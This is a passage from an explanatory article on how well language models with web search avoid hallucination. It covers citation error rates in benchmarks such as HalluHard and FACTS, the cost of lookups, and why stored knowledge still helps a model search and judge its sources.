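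Search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% on the research questions, but the cited sources still didn't support 51.6% of the claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may then find the right paper, see only a summary and fill in the details from memory.

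These rates overstate how often the models were wrong, especially without search, because a true claim also fails if the model cites the wrong source for it. The judging program makes mistakes too; it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The models in both benchmarks are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Does stored knowledge still matter?

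Results on short questions suggest that a model's poor recall of rare entities matters less than it did. A small model with a good search engine can answer questions that a much larger one gets wrong from memory, and users can check the source. Someone who needs only the capital of Palau has little reason to rely on the model's memory.

Cost, a common argument against looking things up, depends on the size of the task. The searches for HalluHard's judging program cost about $0.11 for 120 claims. At that rate, the searches for a table of 1,000 facts would cost less than a dollar, while those for the 38.4 million triples in GPTKB 2.0 would cost about $35,000. Having a model read the results costs extra and takes time. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, adding a retrieved paragraph nearly doubled the response time of a model with 6 billion parameters.

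Long answers are a bigger problem. A description in RiDiC contains around 30 facts. Even if a model looked up every one and got each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 30 would be right in only

0.95³⁰ = 21% of cases.

In FACTS, models made three to five searches per question. With so few searches for a whole description, a model would have to rely on memory for any fact missing from the pages it found.

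A model also needs some knowledge to search well. One kind of FACTS question replaces a name with a description, as in "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?" A model that has not learned that she was married to John Lennon must find his name before it can search for his birthplace, and if it finds the wrong name, it will look up the wrong person. On questions of this kind, earlier Gemini models scored 30% without search and only 38% with it.

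The model must also detect when it needs to search. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined questions about invented artworks and papers but tended to make up answers about real, little-known ones. This fits the earlier finding that a slightly familiar name can suppress a model's default refusal. A model that controls when it searches might not search in these cases.

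Finally, stored knowledge can help a model notice a bad source. A web page from before 2006 will give Koror as Palau's capital, which was correct at the time, and a model that has stored something about the later move has a reason to look for a newer page. A model that knows roughly how long rivers are might question Wikidata's figure of 1.6 miles for the Chicago River. But having the knowledge isn't enough, since GPT-3 abandoned correct answers after reading a useless paragraph. For an obscure village, a model may have stored nothing that could contradict the source, so it would have to compare several sources instead.
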